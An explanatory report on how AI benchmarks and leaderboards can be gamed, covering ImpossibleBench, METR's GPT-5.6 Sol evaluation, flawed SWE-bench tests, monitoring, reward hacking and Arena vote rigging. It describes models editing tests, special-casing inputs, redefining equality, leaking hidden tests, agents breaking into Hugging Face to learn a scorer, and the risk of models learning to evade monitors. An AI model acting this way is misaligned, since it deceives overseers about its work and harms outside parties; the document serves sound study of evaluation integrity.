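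A wrong patch that passes its tests may be an honest mistake or an exploit. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) distinguish the two by making honest success impossible. They used a language model to change the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value. For example, a test might require `is_prime(7)` to be false. In the "conflicting" version, the suite requires two different results for the same input.

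The instructions told the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any faulty tests. A pass therefore means the model broke the instructions. The researchers discarded altered SWE-bench tests that the gold patch or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They also used 103 short algorithm problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. By default, the models could read and edit the tests and submit repeatedly, with feedback on the tests they failed.

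GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, and all the models tested averaged 38%. The models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form, possibly because finding a shortcut also requires some understanding of the code.

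The models cheated in different ways. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing, changed how Python compares values, or stored information between calls. GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, which let it pass two tests that expected different error codes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often the test had called it and returned a different database name the second time.

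The models had no honest way to pass these tests, so the rates don't measure how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Some passes may also come from confusion. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task and justified it as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

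### When cheating decides the score

In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

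| How METR treated detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each method makes an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting every exploit as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting exploits as successes credits it with tasks it may not have been able to solve. Excluding exploits removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a long horizon. Under all three methods, any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

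METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

Some scorers are so poorly protected that a high score requires no skill at the task. In April 2026, Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a program built by Berkeley researchers had scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

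Attempts to learn about a scorer can also do damage outside the evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the scorer worked.

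### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also reject programs that do what the task asks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

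In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the task description, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one task described a single issue in a mathematics library, but its tests covered all three issues that the library's developers had fixed in the same patch.

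The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, so about 16% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed even if every other task is sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

METR's maintainers found fewer problems with the tests. When they reviewed patches that had failed, they found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as about 19%. METR also counted only cases in which a model had written a valid patch, while OpenAI looked for tests that could reject one.

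Tests with hidden requirements limit how much better coding can raise a model's score. They also favour models that remember the original solution from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled a required parameter from the project's release notes. If developers use the same tests as a reward, a correct program can receive no reward, while a model that guesses or finds the hidden requirements receives the full reward.

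OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30%.

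Some of these faults make a task easier to pass. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If the engineers are right that only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, at least 14.4 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Weak tests can explain at most 9.4 of those points. The rest must come from tasks with other faults, such as hidden requirements, which a model can meet by guessing correctly or by finding or remembering the original solution.

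There is some evidence that models looked up solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Hidden tests, new tests and isolated scorers

Hiding the tests prevents a model from copying answers from them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the cheating rate on the altered SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, because visible tests help clarify what the program should do. Hidden tests can still be weak. SWE-bench hides its tests, yet about one in five patches that passed them failed the tests added by *SWE-ABS*.

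Read-only tests are a compromise in which the model can read the tests, but the researchers restore the original files before scoring, so edits don't affect the score. This brought back most of the lost performance in Zhong and colleagues' experiments and worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It doesn't prevent a model from special-casing the test inputs or returning objects that compare as equal to everything.

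New tests drawn after the model has finished can expose special-casing, as in the example with 1,000 requirements, but they easily miss rare errors. Twenty random numbers from 1 to 1,000 would expose either of the two wrong prime-number functions about 97% of the time, but they would expose a function that is wrong for only one of the 1,000 numbers 2% of the time. Finding such errors requires tests aimed at likely mistakes, such as tests built from mutants.

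Each new test also needs a known correct answer. That answer is easy to find for prime numbers, but *SWE-ABS* relies on the gold patch, which doesn't exist for a new problem. With a gold patch, stronger tests are fairly cheap. *SWE-ABS* cost about $5 for each task in which it exposed a wrong patch, compared with $80 for *UTBoost*.

An auditor can also look for special-casing in the code. *TestJack* (2026) searches for values that match the tests' inputs or expected answers, then changes the suspicious input slightly. In the special-cased function, it would find the numbers 7 and 11, and the function would fail a new test with 13. A match alone is weak evidence of special-casing, since correct programs also contain fixed values.

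*TestJack* also looks for code that imitates the correct response to an error. For example, a program that reads files might have to report a "decoding error" when a file is damaged. A version that reports a decoding error whenever anything goes wrong would pass a test for this, even though it gives the same error for a missing file.

A submitted program that runs in the same process as the tests can interfere with the comparison or look for the answers. A safer scorer runs the program outside that process and accepts only plain data, such as numbers and text, which rules out objects that define their own equality check. The program should also have no access to the tests while it runs, because it may reveal them in its output, as GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions did.

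The model may also find the answer somewhere unrelated to the scorer. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the solution from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked these sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

If these second-hand figures are right, the model had looked up solutions to about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 percentage points. It could therefore solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The same reasoning applies to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it.

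### Stricter instructions and monitoring

Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on short problems than on realistic tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, Zhong and colleagues first told the models to implement the task and pass all the tests without changing them, and GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems. They then told the models to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape the code to pass it. This lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

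Letting the OpenAI models end a task immediately by asking for human help worked better. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating may therefore have come from being asked to try again after each failure. Across all the models, allowing several attempts raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

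Developers can also have another language model read the record of each attempt and look for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the altered LiveCodeBench problems. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, used as monitors, caught 42% to 50% and 57% to 65% respectively. A monitor accepted the backward-compatibility argument, among other explanations.

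These detection rates would be too low to remove the incentive to cheat during training. If a monitor catches 65% of exploits and reduces their reward from 1 to 0, an exploit still earns 0.35 on average, while an honest failure earns 0. Giving each detected exploit a reward below −0.54 would make cheating worse than honest failure on average. But exploits that the monitor never detects would keep their full reward, so training could shift the model towards those.

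*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that test results alone aren't enough, because a patch can be correct even if the model copied it from the project's records. Closing known leaks in the environment reduced the reward advantage of several such shortcuts. For shortcuts that depend on how the model behaves, the paper adds a monitor that checks every step of an attempt during training.

Monitoring also makes a low rate of detected cheating harder to interpret. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. METR saw it as a good sign that OpenAI did not train the model against its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

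### What reward hacking teaches beyond the tests

A model that learns to exploit tests may also behave worse in unrelated situations. Anthropic studied this in a production reinforcement learning setting in November 2025. According to the summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), models that learned reward hacking also became severely misaligned, meaning their behaviour conflicted with what their developers intended.

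The study also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes reward hacking as acceptable and developers remove that prompt after training. The models still learned to hack the reward, but the wider misalignment disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to exploit tests against its instructions learns to disregard instructions in general. If the prompt permits the exploit, the model can earn the reward without disobeying.

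*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both effects in a simple open-source training environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Reward hacking increased misalignment, and inoculation prompting reduced it. Training in robust environments also reduced misalignment, which supports the view that hacking, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the increase.

The paper also describes an attempt to change the model's beliefs about reward hacking before reinforcement learning began, by training it on synthetic documents. Later tests suggested that the model had adopted the new belief, but reward hacking still increased misalignment. The same technique could influence what the model learned from reinforcement learning by creating a new association, but not by overriding an existing one.

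Inoculation prompting doesn't repair the tests, so the model can still earn a reward for a wrong program. It may also hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Inoculation Adapters* cites a 2026 study in which prompts similar in form to the training prompt brought the misbehaviour back, even when their literal meaning was harmless or the opposite of the training prompt's. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary prompts could miss this misbehaviour. The paper therefore replaces the prompt with an adapter, an addition to the model that developers use during training and remove before release. The aim is to avoid leaving the model with a form of words that can trigger the misbehaviour.

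## Public rankings of language models

Developers often advertise a new model by its place in a public ranking. Some rankings use fixed sets of questions, as the coding benchmarks do, and others collect votes from the public. The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Its ratings are a proxy for how useful people find each model. They are based on a sample, since they depend on who visits the site and what those visitors ask, and they summarise each model's votes as a single number.

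### From votes to a rating

A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. If the two models have ratings x and y, the predicted probability that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((y − x)/400)).

A model rated 1,300 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 in 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of their battles. A 10-point lead gives an expected win rate of 51.4%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

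The site first used Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and change after every game. As Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, it then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. Bradley–Terry finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

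Ratings based on few votes are imprecise. If a model is compared only with equally strong models whose ratings are known, and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 3.5 after 10,000.

A one-place difference in rank can therefore mean very little. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work at MIT and IBM Research in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. The top two models were practically tied, and in both removed votes the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets change a rating more than a loss to an equally rated model does.

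### Publishing the best of many variants

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants of a model under code names, and each receives 1,000 votes. Their ratings will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Choosing the highest-rated variant is best-of-n selection with the rating as the proxy. The highest of 27 normally distributed values is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen variant will look about 22 points better than it is.

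*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants of Meta's models on the Arena shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's separate vision ranking. Google had 10 private variants on the main ranking in the first three months of 2025. Developers saw the private results and could choose which variant to release, while the other scores stayed secret. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

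*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model were submitted to LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could be due to chance. That is correct, but a developer can still exploit chance differences by publishing only the higher score, which here would have ranked the same model four places above the lower score.

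The size of the gain is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

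Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the expected gain, in rating points, from publishing the best of 27 equal variants. He estimated the gain from real votes by repeatedly resampling 4,676 Arena battles, and he also had language models judge the same battles. The table shows the expected gains.

| Who decides the battles | Median of 163 votes per model | Projected to 3,464 votes per model |
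|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge with one set of instructions | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, each with five sets of instructions | 32 | 7 |

With human voters, the gain comes from luck in which battles a model gets, so it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. A gain of 45 points at 163 votes would fall to about 10 points at 3,464 votes (45 × √(163/3,464)). The same calculation gives about 12 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes, close to LMArena's figure of 11. The critics' figure of 100 points therefore looks far too high for a model with thousands of votes.

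With a single judge, most of the gain remains however many battles there are, because it comes from the choice of judge and instructions. Messing treats this choice as part of the random variation between attempts. This assumption fits a developer who runs an open benchmark under many settings and reports the best result. It fits a ranking with one fixed judge less well, because that judge's bias would affect 27 equal variants in much the same way.

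LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. When the variants differ in quality, much of the gain from choosing the top scorer is real. For example, if the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and the chance errors have a standard deviation of 5, the top scorer's measured rating will on average be about 22 points above the mean, and about 18 of those points will reflect its higher true rating.

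A real gain in rating means only that voters would keep preferring the variant they tested. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement in which the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators also added the version that Meta had released on Hugging Face. More votes on the customised model would have made its rating more precise, but they would not have measured the model people could download.

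### Access to votes and prompts

Private variants also give developers more data, because a developer who serves a model through its own interface receives every prompt the Arena sends to it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%.

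LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles, compared with the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this gap arises because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%. Neither total changes the finding that two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

The prompts are useful for training because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain from training on them, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard (Arena-Hard-Auto), which uses prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the opponent.

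| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell slightly, so the training didn't make the model better in general. LMArena objects that the result shows nothing about the Arena itself because ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark without human votes. The experiment doesn't show how far human voters would have shared GPT-4o's preference. But the prompts came from the Arena, so it would be surprising if none of the gain carried over to the Arena.

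### Disclosure, caps and fresh votes

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. The best of three equally good variants scores on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. To control selection, the limit has to cover all variants tested before a release.

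Disclosure lets readers correct for selection, although it doesn't prevent it. Someone who sees 27 similar ratings can tell that the highest is probably due to luck. Disclosure also reveals unreleased models to rivals, which many developers would want to avoid. By May 2025, Arena had run over 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models.

The site has adopted neither recommendation in full. Under the rules Arena (2026) published in April, every developer may test several variants if there is capacity. The site sends the results privately to the developer, who can withdraw a variant before the test ends. But once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and the site publishes the score.

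The main change in LMArena's 2026 rules is that any model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had promised this label only for developers who tested more than ten variants in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes came in.

Fresh votes correct lucky scores because the developer didn't use them to choose a model. A 22-point bias shrinks to about 7 points if the rating combines 1,000 votes from the selection stage with 2,000 later ones, and disappears if the rating uses only the later votes. Fresh votes don't fix unequal access to data, though, and the site still shares conversations from private tests with the developers.

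### Planted votes

Anyone can vote on the Arena, so a developer's supporters could try to raise its model's rating directly, but they first have to identify the model, because its name is hidden. The site discards votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it, but an answer's style can also identify the model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, identified open-weight models with a precision of over 80% by calculating which candidate model was most likely to have written the text.

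Raising a target model's rank by voting only for it is slow. The site has 190 models, so the target appears in only about 1% of battles, and Min and colleagues cite an estimate that rising one place takes over 10,000 interactions. Votes on other models also help, because the Bradley–Terry model links all the ratings. If the target is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's rating and may put the target ahead.

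Min and colleagues tested this strategy on a copy of the ranking built from 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of planted votes could raise a model's rank. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 votes on 55 models, and planted votes for the target whenever it appeared and for the weaker model otherwise. Fewer than 2,000 planted votes moved some models up two or three places, and 10,000 moved some up 15. A slower method, which recalculated the ratings before every vote, moved models up by up to 20 places.

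They also describe two attacks that don't require anyone to recognise a model. One is to add copies of a third model that the target beats unusually often. For example, the target might win 90% of its battles against this model while its closest rival wins only 70%. Adding copies makes these matchups a larger share of all battles, which raises the target's rating relative to its rival's. Ten copies lifted one model from 19th place to 4th. The other attack is to write prompts in a language that the target handles better than its rivals and then vote honestly. Combining the attacks raised a model by up to 45 places.

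These results come from simulations on stored votes, so they don't show that anyone has manipulated the Arena or that its operators would fail to notice. An attack near the top of the ranking still takes many votes. *InterPol* (2026) estimates that moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first would take 45,800 interactions if the attacker voted only for o3, and 22,200 if the attacker also voted against higher-ranked rivals.

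If each internet address were limited to 100 votes a day, one person using a single address would need over seven months to cast the roughly 22,200 votes required for the smaller attack. The limit would therefore stop a lone enthusiast, but a company could spread the votes over 222 addresses and finish in a day.

### Test questions in the training data

Questions in a fixed benchmark can end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Bansal and Maini (2025) note in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, come from American contests available on the web, and that MMLU uses practice questions for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so avoiding every copy of these questions is hard. A model that has memorised an answer gets the mark even if it can't solve the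 problem.

Researchers can measure contamination with a parallel test, a set of newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the old questions and can solve 70% of the rest. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% on the old test and 70% on the new one. With 1,000 questions in each test, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 4 percentage points, so a parallel test of that size can miss mild contamination.

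Bansal and Maini cite three studies from 2024 on altered versions of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Models that scored well on the original did significantly worse on the altered versions. The models may have memorised the original answers, but the altered questions may also have been harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were.

Rewording a question can also cause a model to answer it incorrectly, even if the model has never seen the question before. Messing cites a 2026 study in which changes that preserved a question's meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance. In another study he cites, small changes to the order of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking. Comparing several models helps to separate these causes. If two models score the same on the old test, but one drops by ten points on the new test and the other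 by two, harder questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A parallel test also misses training that targets a benchmark's format without using its questions. Such training raises scores on both the old and new questions, so no gap appears between the two scores. In the ArenaHard experiment, for example, training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but hardly changed accuracy on MMLU. A test in a different format is more likely to reveal such specialisation.

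### Estimating a full score from a few questions

Running a model on thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers sometimes select a few and estimate the full score from them. One method uses earlier models' results to group questions that the same models tend to answer correctly. It then picks one question from each group and weights it by the group's size.

For example, a benchmark of 1,000 questions might have groups of 600, 300 and 100. A model that correctly answers the questions representing the first and third groups gets an estimated score of 70%. A practical version would use many more groups, but the calculation is the same.

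The estimate depends on a pattern in the results of earlier models, which had no special training on the selected questions. If a developer trains the model on the question for the second group, the estimate rises to 100%, while the true score may rise by only one question in 1,000. A short benchmark with published questions is easier to exploit than the full one because each memorised answer counts for hundreds of others. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing new representative questions for each test or checking the estimate on a random sample of the remaining questions.

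ArenaHard is a shortened benchmark in a broader sense, since its 500 prompts are meant to predict a ranking based on millions of votes. Its correlation with the Arena's ranking is 98.6%. Yet the null model, which gives the same reply to every prompt, scored highly on it. The correlation was measured on models that had not been optimised for ArenaHard, so it is little evidence that the benchmark would rank an optimised model correctly.

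### Replacing and hiding the questions

A benchmark can limit contamination by regularly replacing its questions. The new questions need reliable answers, and scores from different editions are comparable only if the questions are equally hard. The Arena's prompts change constantly, which can affect its ranking, as Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation. Four models competed on two kinds of task, and the second kind gradually became more common. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four, because its rating still reflected the old mixture of tasks. An evaluator who changes the questions therefore has to retest the older models.

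Evaluators can also keep the questions secret. This prevents accidental contamination from the web, but a developer who runs the model on its own servers receives the questions during the test, just as it receives the Arena's prompts. To prevent this, the evaluator must run the model itself or have the developer promise not to keep the questions. Repeatedly scoring models on a hidden set also leaks information about it, which is the problem the Ladder addresses.

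New or secret questions don't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn about their scorer, are some evidence of this, because they acted on the belief that they were being scored. The incident doesn't show what they would have done if they had taken the task for ordinary work. To find out, an evaluator would have to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, or compare its test results with records of its normal use.

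### Conflicts of interest among private evaluators

Outsiders can't check the questions or the marking of a secret test, so they have to trust whoever runs it. Bansal and Maini point out that some of these evaluators also do business with the developers they rank. Scale AI sells training data, and its customers include OpenAI and Cohere. It also runs private benchmarks and a ranking by human votes (*SEAL Showdown*). Such a company has a reason to choose questions that suit its customers, although Bansal and Maini saw no sign of this in Scale AI's rankings.

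The Arena's operator may have a similar conflict. According to Sacra, a company-research site, the operator charges customers by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use in their evaluations. If those customers include developers on the leaderboard, a strict cap on the number of variants they test would reduce the operator's revenue.

Rankings can be biased even if everyone acts honestly. Bansal and Maini imagined two companies that each sell training data and rank models. GPT-4o stood in for one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other's. The two models each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the trained copies on 805 new prompts.

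As a judge, GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude preferred that model in only 39.1%. Converted to ratings, the model was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude did. The difference between the judges is much larger than the gain from publishing the best of 27 variants under thousands of human votes. However, language models tend to favour their own style, and human experts may differ less as judges.

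A funder's access to a benchmark's questions is a more direct conflict of interest. ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, which summarises a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but did not disclose this at first. The company also had access to the problems and answers, except for a holdout set. Its o3 model scored 25.3% when no other model had exceeded 2%.

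The article calls this clear cheating, but access to the problems doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. The holdout set allows a direct test, because a model that had learned the accessible problems should do worse on the ones OpenAI never saw.

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish their financial ties and keep their testing staff separate from the staff who produce training data. Readers can use the published ties to judge when to suspect bias, but not how large it is. Separating the staff can stop test questions from leaking, but two teams trained to the same house style may still favour the same answers. A second evaluator with different annotators could help check for this by marking a sample of the answers again.
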